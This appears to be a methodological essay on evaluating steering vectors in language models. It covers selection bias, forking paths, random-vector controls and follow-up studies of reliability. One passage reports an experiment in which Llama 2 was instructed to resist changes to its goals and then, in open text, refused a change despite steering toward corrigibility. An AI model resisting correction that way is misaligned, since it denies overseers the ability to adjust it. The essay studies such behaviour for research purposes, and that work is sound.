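A better argument for reading outputs is that a reader can notice a failure no one thought to score. The GPT-2-XL team added a wedding vector at the front, middle or end of a prompt, generated 100 completions for each position and counted the wedding words. The completions averaged 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words respectively, so the end of the prompt looked best. But many of those completions were broken where they joined the prompt. With the vector at the end, the most likely next words after "I went up to my friend and said" included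 "ceremony" and "dress", which don't fit the sentence but still raise the count of wedding words.

Reading outputs can also show that a measure is bad. The same team had a language model rate how strongly each completion was about weddings, but the ratings often seemed wrong, so the team went back to counting words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that a high score for evil came from words like "cold" and "sad".

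Yang and Jia provide the clearest case because they checked their judge carefully. They used Llama3.3-70B to judge whether a model had taken back its answer. Its judgments matched human labels on 39 of 40 examples from one set of questions and 38 of 40 from the other. They also compared it with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on about 6,000 outputs. The two agreed on more than 97%, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.93 (a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

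They then tried another steering vector on Llama, built from cases where the model had retracted an answer and cases where it hadn't. With this vector, the model retracted 73% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions. But in about 57% of all the retractions, it had only turned the answer into a possessive, writing the person's name followed by "'s friend", "'s teammate" or "'s son". The judge counted these as retractions, which was correct under the definition in its instructions because the model was no longer offering the named person as the answer. The judge wasn't instructed to check whether the sentence was natural, so the high agreement figures didn't measure that.

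Reading the outputs also helped identify the source of the problem. In the data behind this vector, 18% of the retracted examples had the possessive form, compared with 1% of the others, so the vector had probably picked up the phrasing along with the retraction. The pattern persisted at every setting Yang and Jia tried, so adjusting the strength further would have been a waste of time. They could not have learned this from a table of retraction rates.

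### Exploring and proving

These arguments support reading outputs at the exploratory stage, to find a range of strengths, discover what goes wrong and decide what to measure. A mistake at that stage usually does little harm, as long as someone measures the effect afterwards. If Yang and Jia had chosen a poor strength from their ten examples, the retraction rates on more than a thousand other answers would probably have revealed it.

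Their claim that the text stays natural has weaker support. They report no count of awkward phrasings for the belief vector on the larger sets, so the evidence for naturalness is still the inspection of ten examples, and a sample that small can easily miss an occasional fault.

How much a displayed output can prove depends on the claim. The love completion is good evidence that GPT-2-XL can write such a sentence with the vector added, even though the team picked it from 30 completions. The team also concluded that the technique "often works really well". To assess that claim about frequency, a reader needs to know how many prompt pairs, layers and strengths the team tried, and how many failed.

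## How can choosing by impression produce an effect that is not there?

A steering vector that does nothing can seem effective if a researcher reads a few texts at each of many strengths and picks the strength whose texts seem best. Texts vary by chance, so some strength will usually seem best, and the researcher may mistake this chance difference for an effect of steering.

Judging by impression can lead to three errors. Researchers can choose the strength using the same texts they then report as the result, show outputs that are unusually good for the chosen strength, or decide what counts as success after reading the texts. Avoiding one error doesn't prevent the others. For example, if a researcher prints every output at the chosen strength but chose that strength by reading the same outputs, they probably still make the strength look better than it is.

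### Why a single analysis can mislead

The danger is easy to see when someone has tried hundreds of combinations. It is less obvious when they tried one strength, liked the text and stopped. Statisticians and psychologists studied this problem long before anyone steered a language model. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways of testing a hypothesis:

1. The researcher has only one possible test and runs it.
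2. The researcher has several possible tests and picks one before seeing the data.
3. The researcher looks at the data and runs one suitable test, but would have run another if the data had looked different.
4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken argue that researchers who run only one analysis can still have a multiple testing problem if the data determined which analysis they ran. Researchers often answer critics by saying they ran only one, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Calculating it requires considering all the data that chance could have produced, and how the researcher would have analysed each version. Gelman and Loken call these alternatives forking paths. The researcher sees only one data set, so each choice seems to follow naturally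 from the theory.

Their examples include two psychology papers published in the same journal in 2013. One compared women's clothing on days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with their clothing on all other days. The other, on voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. The clothing paper reported an effect across all women, while the voting paper reported opposite effects in single and married women. Both found statistical significance. The choice of analysis matters even if neither team tried the other's.

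Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such open decisions "researcher degrees of freedom". These decisions include when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. They attribute the resulting errors to unclear standards and the wish for a significant result, and explicitly not to malice. To show how serious the problem can be, they ran a real experiment with 20 students. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song (p = 0.040).

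Simmons and colleagues also simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% gave a false positive in 12.6% of them when the researcher could run three conditions, such as low, medium and high, and report any two or all three. Someone who sweeps steering strengths has much the same freedom. The rate rose to 60.7% when the researcher could also use a second outcome measure, add observations after a failed test, and choose whether to adjust for gender. The simulations counted an experiment as a false positive if any permitted analysis gave a significant result, so these rates apply to a researcher willing to try them all.

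The error can arise even when a researcher accepts the first strength tried. Suppose every strength has a true average score of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 2, and scores vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.6. The researcher reads five texts at one strength, accepts it if they average at least 1.2, and otherwise tries another. If averages follow a bell curve, the first strength passes 23% of the time, and when it passes, its texts average about 1.36. A researcher who accepts the fourth strength overstates its score by the same 0.36 on average, because the stopping rule causes the error regardless of the number of attempts.

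### The forks in a steering study

A steering study has at least eight forks, and a careful researcher could defend several options at each.

| Choice | Defensible options |
|---|---|
| Vector | Difference of means, a single pair of prompts, an SAE feature |
| Layer | The layer an earlier paper used, or the best of several |
| Token positions | The last token, the whole prompt, every generated token |
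| Strength | The weakest with a visible effect, or the one with the highest score |
| Prompts | Open-ended or factual, with or without those the model refuses |
| Random seed | One seed, or an average over several |
| Coherence threshold | 70, 75 or 80 out of 100 |
| Score | A count of concept words, a rating of the concept, a combined rating |

With two options for each of eight choices, a study has 256 possible versions. A researcher who sees a weak effect at one layer has a good reason to try another, because the best layer varies between models. If the first few texts had looked better, the researcher would have had an equally good reason to keep the first layer.

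Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, apply this reasoning to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses rather than ones learned in training. They warn that a large enough search is almost certain to produce false positives. They recommend preregistration and a multiverse analysis, which reports results for every reasonable combination of settings so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on a few of those combinations.

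Gelman and Loken note that forking paths do little harm when real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. They are not a concern when a vector makes a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, but they matter much more for a claim that one method beats another by a few points, or that an effect appears in a tenth of outputs.

### How much the best strength overstates its effect

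Many steering studies report average scores without p-values, but choosing the best average creates a bias of its own. Suppose a researcher compares k strengths that are all equally good, with a true average score of μ. The average observed at strength i is

observed average = μ + SE · zᵢ, where SE = σ / √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores between texts, n is the number of prompts (with one text for each) and zᵢ is a random draw from a standard bell curve. SE is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed average and the true one. Since μ and SE are the same at every strength, the best observed average is μ plus SE times the largest of the k draws. On average, the largest draw is

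cₖ = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. The factor k appears because any of the k draws could be the largest, and Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ is the probability that all the others fall below it. For k = 14, the integral comes to about 1.70, so the best of 14 equal strengths exceeds the truth by about 1.70 standard errors on average.

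The table gives calculated examples for σ = 0.6, again on a scale from 0 to 2. They are not measurements from any model.

| Settings compared | cₖ | Bias with 5 prompts | Bias with 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 1.70 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 100 (ten layers at ten strengths) | 2.51 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

If steering has no effect, μ is also the average score of unsteered text. With 14 strengths and 5 prompts, the useless vector then appears to raise the score by 0.46, almost a quarter of the scale. Adding settings increases the bias slowly, while using ten times as many prompts cuts it by about two-thirds.

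The table assumes that the noise at one strength is independent of the noise at the others, which is rarely true. Researchers normally use the same prompts at every strength, and a prompt that tends to produce cheerful answers raises the joy score at all of them. If ρ is the correlation between the noise at any two strengths, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because the shared part of the noise doesn't affect which strength scores highest. In the illustration with 14 strengths and 5 prompts, ρ = 0.5 reduces the bias from 0.46 to 0.32, and ρ = 0.9 reduces it to 0.14. The shared noise still raises or lowers the scores at every strength, but it averages out over repeated studies unless the researcher also picked the prompts because they worked well.

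Real differences between strengths also reduce the bias. For two strengths whose true averages differ by d standard errors, and whose noise is independent, the bias is √2 · φ(d/√2) standard errors. This is 0.56 when the averages are equal, 0.21 when d = 2 and 0.06 when d = 3. The bias shrinks because a clearly better strength wins almost every time, whether its noise is high or low. In a real sweep, many strengths do nothing or ruin the text, and only a few near the peak are likely to be chosen, so the bias is usually well below the figure for 14 equal strengths.

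The bias is therefore largest when the strengths are equally good, which is also when the choice between them matters least. Reading a few texts can be a sensible way to choose a strength even when it gives a poor estimate of that strength's effect.

### Clean samples and striking examples

Small samples also make a strength look safer than it is. If a fraction f of all outputs at one strength are broken, the chance that ten outputs are all clean is (1 − f)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when f is 26%, so at 95% confidence, ten clean outputs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. (Yang and Jia chose their settings on ten examples.) Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 clean outputs in a row.

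Even this calculation is too generous if the researcher chose the strength because its outputs were clean. Suppose each of 14 strengths ruins one text in five on average. Any given strength then has an 11% chance of producing ten clean texts in a row. If the noise is independent across strengths, the chance that at least one of the 14 does so is 80%.

Choosing which outputs to show can cause a different error, even when the strength was fixed in advance. If an effect appears in a fraction p of samples, the best of k samples will show it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An effect that appears in 30% of samples will therefore appear in 66% of best-of-3 displays, and one that appears in only 5% of samples will appear in 79% of best-of-30 displays.

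Showing steered and unsteered text side by side can still suggest an effect that isn't there if the researcher chooses both texts. Suppose a vector has no effect and 30% of all texts are cheerful with or without it. In 21% of randomly drawn pairs, the steered text will be cheerful and the unsteered one won't. If the researcher generates three texts of each kind and picks the most striking pair, the chance of finding such a pair rises to 64%. Turner and colleagues disclosed that they picked their printed pairs this way, so readers can allow for it.

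### Deciding what counts after reading

A reader who is open to many possible effects will often find one by chance. For example, a researcher who builds a vector for calm might find the steered texts no calmer, but noticeably slower and more polite. The vector may represent gentleness, but the difference may also be due to chance.

Suppose a vector has no effect, and a reader compares five steered texts with five unsteered ones. A trait that occurs in half of all texts has a 5.5% chance of appearing in at least three more of the steered texts than of the unsteered ones. If the reader would have accepted any of ten such traits, unrelated to each other, as an effect, the chance that at least one shows a gap this large is 43%. This is true even if the reader only considers the trait that stands out and never thinks about the other nine. Simmons and colleagues found the same problem with far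 less freedom to choose. In their work, choosing between two correlated outcome measures and their average raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%.

A researcher can have good reasons to change a measure after reading outputs, as when Taimeskhanov and colleagues tightened their judge's instructions on what counts as evil. But the texts that suggested a new definition of success aren't independent evidence for it. New texts can provide that evidence if the researcher doesn't change the definition again after reading them.

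### The best of seven strengths, ten times over

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) present HARP, a method in which a language model agent builds a direction for a requested concept. They compared HARP's directions with SAE features as steering vectors for ten concepts in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They tried seven strengths for each method, and a judge rated each text from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

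For each concept, the paper took the best overall score at any of the seven strengths, and then averaged the ten best scores. HARP scored 0.20 and the SAE features 0.02. The paper says it follows the AxBench protocol, which chooses strengths on separate prompts, but it describes no such separation in its own test. If it used the same texts to choose each strength and to score it, both averages contain selection bias.

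Averaging over ten concepts reduces noise but doesn't remove this bias, because selection pushes all ten scores upwards. Suppose that at every strength HARP's texts score 1 on a tenth of prompts and 0 on the rest, so the true average is 0.10. With ten prompts per concept and independent noise, the best-scoring of seven strengths would score 0.24 on average.

Each method was tried at seven strengths, but the selection bias doesn't cancel between them. The SAE features scored zero at every strength for nine of the ten concepts, so choosing the best strength couldn't raise their scores on those concepts. Selection may therefore explain part of HARP's lead, but probably not all of it, because HARP was also better at detecting the same concepts in existing text, a test that involves no steering strength. HARP scored 0.89 on that test and the SAE features scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1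 is perfect.

Selection makes the poor SAE result more convincing because even the best of seven strengths failed for nine concepts, though those seven strengths could have missed a usable range. But the paper's main claim of a tenfold advantage is fragile, because the SAE average of 0.02 comes entirely from one concept, references to JSON (a data format).

Balasubramanian and Feizi also report average concept ratings of 0.78 for HARP and 0.42 for the SAE features. They chose the strengths again for these figures, this time to maximise the concept rating alone, so the 0.78 and the 0.20 may describe different texts, and there may be no single strength that achieves both. HARP's fluency and relevance collapsed at strengths of 200 and above, so some of the highest concept ratings may come from unusable outputs. The paper omits error bars on the grounds that they would be much smaller than the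 effects. Error bars wouldn't reveal selection bias anyway, because they measure random variation, not consistent error in one direction.

### Detecting an injected thought

Selection also affects *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a well-known study by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that tested whether models can notice a steering vector in their own activations. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about, while adding a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to detect an injected thought and named the right concept, without mentioning the concept before making that claim.

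Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout the model, with 50 trials for each combination. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and a strength of 2. A strength of 4 worked about as well.

The 20% success rate is the best of many results, so it is probably somewhat too high. For example, if four settings each had a true success rate of 15%, the best of them would show about 20% on average. But selection alone can't plausibly explain the whole effect. In 100 control trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one, so its rate of false claims is below 3% at 95% confidence. If injection made no difference and the success rate was 3%, ten or more successes in 50 trials would happen about twice in a million attempts, so even a search over a hundred settings would almost never find such a result.

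Lindsey also tested the best layer and a strength of 2, both fixed by the main experiment, on new lists of famous people, countries, verbs and nouns. The model succeeded on some trials in every category. This checks the chosen settings only partially, because the prompt was the same.

The comparison between models is more affected by selection bias. For each model, Lindsey took the success rate at the best layer and strength, then subtracted the rate of false claims in trials without injection. Those trials have no layer or strength to choose, so selection raises only the success rate. The bias hardly matters for Opus 4.1, but a difference of a few percentage points for a weaker model could be noise.

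The study also shows why choosing settings and choosing outputs are separate errors. Lindsey calls the first printed transcripts cherry-picked because the strengths and the prompts used to build the vectors were not chosen at random. The model always took its most probable next token, so the answers themselves were not cherry-picked.

The trials without injection rule out a general habit of claiming to detect thoughts, but not the possibility that adding any vector makes the model more likely to say yes. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The model did not say yes more often, which is good evidence against a general bias towards agreement.

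A bias could still affect only questions the model is less certain about, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It reports that injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions that the model often got wrong. The largest change on an introspection question was 39.1 points, but in several conditions the probability changed more on the confusing questions.

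The same concern applies to one of Lindsey's tests. When the prompt was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, yet only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Someone who decided afterwards to count every "yes" as a success would have reported a large effect.

Requiring the model to name the right concept helps less than one might expect because, as Lindsey acknowledges, once a model has said that it detects a thought, steering would naturally make it talk about the injected concept. The main question is therefore whether something other than detection could have caused the "yes". Random vectors worked only at a larger size, equal to that of a concept vector at strength 8, and then in just 9 of 100 trials. The vector's direction clearly matters, but a large enough vector with no intended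 meaning sometimes works too.

Even if one model passes a control at one strength, it may fail at another strength, and other models may fail too. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which studies small models, uses similar control questions, whose correct answer is no, at identical injection settings. Greater strength changed the models' bias towards "yes" without changing their sensitivity to the injection. Choosing a strength for such a model by counting "yes" answers would therefore select for the bias.

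Researchers can test for detection without relying on the best layer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on a Qwen and a Llama model with 821 concepts, and found detection rates above zero in both models using the results from every layer. Neither model made a false claim without injection, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the actual rates of false claims could be as high as about 10% and 6%. Researchers also choose how to word the prompt. Lindsey used only one or a few templates for each experiment and warns that the results may depend heavily on that choice.

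## What happened when impressions of steering were tested?

The GPT-2-XL demonstrations of 2023 suggested that a few minutes of trial and error could produce a vector that works. Later researchers measured steering on hundreds or thousands of inputs and confirmed that it can change what a model writes. But they also found that it often fails on individual inputs, may not carry over from one format to another, and can do damage that a good example doesn't show.

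### Grading the wedding vector

One of the earliest checks was a small experiment posted on a forum in 2023. It compared the hand-made wedding vector with alternatives built from phrases ChatGPT had written, with the same strength and other settings. GPT-3 read each completion and answered whether it was about weddings. The probability it gave to "Yes" was the score, from 0 to 1.

The experimenter had not expected the ranking. "Wedding Planning Adventures" minus "Adventures in self-discovery" was among the best pairs, although the two phrases hardly match word for word. The ranking also changed with the prompt. The third-place vector did very well on one prompt and badly on another, so anyone who tested it on only one of those prompts would have misjudged it. An average of the top three vectors beat each of the three, and therefore the hand-made vector too.

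The score measured only whether weddings came up, so it favored outputs that were obsessed with them. A reader of the post pointed out that the averaged vector made the model respond to a prompt about science and superstition by going straight to weddings, and suggested a lower strength. The experimenter replied that obsession had been the aim. Every candidate also ran at the same strength, so a low score could mean either that the vector was poor or that it needed a different strength.

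### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the effect of steering varies from one input to the next. They used contrastive activation addition (CAA), which builds a difference-of-means vector from questions paired with opposite answers. They tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 multiple-choice datasets covering personality traits, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), truthfulness and attitudes relevant to AI risk.

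They ran the test questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they computed

m(α) = logit of the answer that shows the trait − logit of the other answer

A logit is the score that the softmax turns into a probability. They fitted a straight line to m(α) and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 1 means raising α by 1 multiplies the odds of the trait-showing answer by about 2.7. A negative slope means the vector makes that answer less likely, which is the opposite of its intended effect.

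Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets they made up almost half of the questions. A demonstration easily hides this, because even if a vector moves only 55% of inputs in the intended direction, someone who tries three prompts and prints the best result has a 91% chance of finding a success.

Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels so that the vector wouldn't encode a preference for "A" or "B", but the models were still easier to steer towards "B" in a dataset on corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction) and towards "A" in one on self-awareness. These biases explained much of the variation for some datasets but left most of it unexplained for others.

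The team also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked on the original prompts tended to keep working, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

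A badly chosen strength can't explain the reversals, because the slope is calculated from all seven strengths. On a question with a negative slope, raising α generally makes the result worse.

Rewording the examples used to build the vector does not solve the problem either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for building vectors. All seven had a positive effect on average, but each often had the opposite effect on individual samples. These vectors are averages of activation differences, and the 2026 follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that they tend to work better when those differences point in similar directions. A researcher can check how similar the directions are before generating any text.

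### From multiple choice to open text

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that researchers had relied mainly on "subjective demonstrations" to evaluate steering. They set four requirements for a better test:

1. It should resemble the open-ended writing for which people will use the vector.
2. It should take account of the model's probabilities, and not only the words it happened to produce.
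3. It should allow comparisons between different behaviours.
4. It should compare the steered model with an informative baseline.

Researchers instructed Llama 2 7B to resist any change to its goals, then steered it towards corrigibility at a strength of 2. When they asked in multiple-choice form whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone, the model chose "Yes, I authorize this change". When they asked again without the answer options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

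In the other example, they steered the model towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. The prompt offered a car now or a better one in a year, and ended just before the choice. The model wrote that it preferred the "latter", so the vector seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and short-sighted words together had more than half the total probability. Without steering, none of the ten most probable words was short-sighted. With another random seed, the same vector could easily have seemed to work.

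The case against demonstrations rests partly on two demonstrations, each based on a single printed response. These examples show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

For their main test, Pres and colleagues used 50 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours: truthfulness, myopia and corrigibility. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. The researchers then measured the probability Llama 2 assigned to each continuation, with and without steering. They concentrated on the cases where the unsteered model least favoured the behaviour, because steering a model towards an answer it already favours reveals little.

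The table gives results for the hardest quarter of the continuations, in rescaled units of log-likelihood. A good vector should have positive numbers in both columns. Inference-time intervention (ITI), a different method, adjusts selected attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

| Intervention | Rise in matching continuations | Fall in opposing continuations |
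|---|---|---|
| ITI, towards truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, away from hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, towards hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, towards corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, towards myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The myopia vector made short-sighted continuations slightly less likely, but it lowered the likelihood of far-sighted ones more. The balance therefore still moved towards myopia, though not in the way a user would want. Pres and colleagues conclude that CAA works less well than earlier reports had suggested.

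The evidence for that is fairly weak. A quarter of 50 is only about twelve continuations, and the table has no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise. Pres and colleagues also fixed the strength at 2, and another strength might have done better. Llama 2 didn't write the continuations it scored. They acknowledge that text from GPT-4 may be unlike anything Llama 2 would produce, so their test doesn't fully meet their own first requirement.

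Raj later provided stronger evidence on the same problem. In four newer or comparable models, he used multiple-choice questions to choose the steering settings, then generated open-ended answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which were steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
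| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. It lowered refusal but could not raise it, and hallucination rose slightly whether Raj steered toward or away from it. Steering that works on multiple-choice questions can therefore also work in open-ended text, but this has to be checked for each behaviour.

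### Steering whole summaries

Summarising is a more practical test, because a summary has to stay faithful to its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025; published in Findings of EACL 2026), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They made each vector from 100 pairs of texts and tried eleven strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 articles per setting.

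Tests confirmed much of what demonstrations had suggested. Steering reliably changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries across datasets and model sizes. The exception was toxicity, which generally appeared only at strengths above 2, where the text was already deteriorating. This was probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid toxicity.

In the smallest Llama model, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt. Asking for optimism raised this to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength α = 1 and 0.79 at α = 2. In larger models, instructions worked about as well as steering and barely harmed the text. Using both gave the strongest control. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached sentiments of about ±0.5 at strengths of ±0.5 when the prompt asked for the same sentiment, but needed strengths of about ±1.5 without such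 a prompt.

Quality fell substantially in every model beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, though it fell less in larger models. Braun and colleagues report that as strength increases, models first invent facts that suit the target, then repeat words associated with it. Models invented facts more often when the researchers steered sentiment than when they steered readability.

Someone who chooses a strength by reading outputs will easily notice repetition, but they won't easily notice an invented fact in a fluent summary unless they check the original article. The strength that seems to produce the most convincingly cheerful summary may be one at which the model has started to invent good news.

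### A commercial tool at its default strength

Auto Steer, a tool built by the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a request such as "be funny", finds relevant SAE features and sets their values, so users don't have to search by hand. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 14 such requests on 171 questions from MMLU. The paper compared Auto Steer with putting the request in the prompt, with doing both, and with making no request, which produced 9,576 responses from each of two Llama models. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

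| Model and measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B, correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B, correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

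Auto Steer produced more of the behaviour than a prompt did, but greatly reduced coherence and accuracy. These averages combine very different requests, however. Without steering, answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 for being professional, so steering could add little, but they scored only 1.0 for humour. Auto Steer made the smaller model much funnier, but its coherence fell to 1.4 and it answered only 32% of questions correctly. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to broken formatting as well as broken reasoning.

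The choice of questions matters too. An earlier pilot used 10 requests and a more varied set of 30 prompts, including stories and personal advice. In that pilot, an instruction in the prompt matched or beat Auto Steer for most behaviours, and Auto Steer lowered coherence by only about 0.6 points. The pilot defined its behaviour scale differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the ranking of the methods also changed.

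Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at the vendor's default strength, which is what many users would get. Results at one strength can't support their description of the trade-off as fundamental, because a lower strength might have kept most of the behaviour and done less harm. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) partly addresses this by varying the strength of several steering methods in two models. None of the methods offered a better trade-off between effect and side effects than prompting.

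Reading outputs is still better than accepting the default strength without checking it. At the default, the humorous answers had an average coherence of 1.4, and anyone who had read a few of them would have turned the strength down.

### Looking for an effect where there should be none

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of AI models has the same problem. It describes a test on an untrained language model with random weights. A standard analysis of 300 film-review sentences still found activations in the model that correlated with whether a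 review was positive.

The paper therefore asks researchers to run their whole method on a system in which there is nothing to find. They can randomise the model's weights, shuffle the labels on the examples or randomly rotate the activations. The results show what the method produces by itself. If B of these null runs give scores to compare with the real one, then

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

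Twenty null runs are enough to reach p = 1/21, just under 0.05. Several of these controls need no retraining and little computing time. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. It doesn't test steering.

For steering, the simplest equivalent is the control that the GPT-2-XL team ran against their anger vector, a random vector of the same norm. One draws a random direction z and rescales it:

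v_random = (norm of the steering vector) × z / (norm of z)

If this vector changes the behaviour as much at the same α, the original direction deserves no credit.

Real steering vectors usually change behaviour more than control vectors do, though the margin varies widely. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding to them, rotation in a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models. For each of 109 chosen settings, Raj compared the real vector with 20 random vectors and with 20 vectors made from the same examples after randomly swapping the labels. On a probability scale, the real vectors shifted the behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the controls shifted it by almost nothing.

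Other models change their behaviour when steered with almost any vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used vectors for sceptical and critical roles to reduce sycophancy, and compared them with ten random vectors. The random vectors lowered the sycophancy score by an average of 0.15 in Gemma and 0.76 in Qwen. In Qwen, the random vectors' effects had a standard deviation of 0.91, and the role vectors lowered the score by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than the random average. Some of the apparent critical thinking in Qwen may therefore have been a general reaction to being steered in any direction.

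The effect of a random direction can also depend on strength. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from story events labelled "social". A random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 points at 32. At a strength of 16, the learned direction still produced a share 23.7 points higher than the random direction did when steering towards social events, and 17.8 points lower when steering away. The experiment used only one random direction, so it can't show how much the effects of random directions vary.

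Matching vectors by norm is also imperfect, because a model's output can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead matched vectors by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. It tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, with analysis rules recorded in advance. On average, 320 random vectors produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect, and none equalled it. So the direction mattered, but a reader who compared steered text only with unsteered text would have credited it with the whole effect, including the quarter or so that random vectors also produced.

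Luo and colleagues also tried a harder control, in which they rebuilt the vector after randomly reversing some of its example pairs. Four of the 320 rebuilt vectors matched or beat the original, so the p-value was 5/321 ≈ 0.016, above their threshold of 0.01. This result is hard to interpret because many of the rebuilt vectors still pointed largely the same way as the original. Beating random vectors proves little, however, because a vector for a related but different concept could also beat all of them. In the same experiment, directions only loosely similar to the original (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical) produced 73% of its effect.

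A more practical check is to also test the model on users who are right. A less sycophantic model should correct users who are wrong but still agree with those who are right. Luo and colleagues tested two models on 64 facts, with two measures for each model. Steering raised all four scores when the user was wrong, but lowered three of them when the user was right. The vector seemed to be making the models contradict users whether or not they were right. Someone who read only the replies to mistaken users would have thought the steering worked well.

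### Why the cost of choosing by eye is still unknown

These studies give good reasons not to infer reliability from a few examples, but they don't show how much harm comes from choosing a strength by reading outputs, because none of them chose a strength that way. The forum experiment used the strength from the original demonstration, Tan and colleagues used a range of strengths, Pres and colleagues fixed theirs at 2, Braun and colleagues reported results at many strengths, and Sprejer and colleagues used a default. The vectors, tasks and measures also differed from those in the early demonstrations, and any of these changes could make steering look worse.

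The published random-vector controls don't isolate selection bias either, because they normally use the random vector at the strength that suited the real one. To measure the bias, a researcher would have to choose the random vector's strength in the same way as the real one's, by trying a range of strengths, reading the outputs and keeping the best. The random vector would then have the same chance to look good by luck, and its apparent effect would show how much the procedure can produce with a useless vector.

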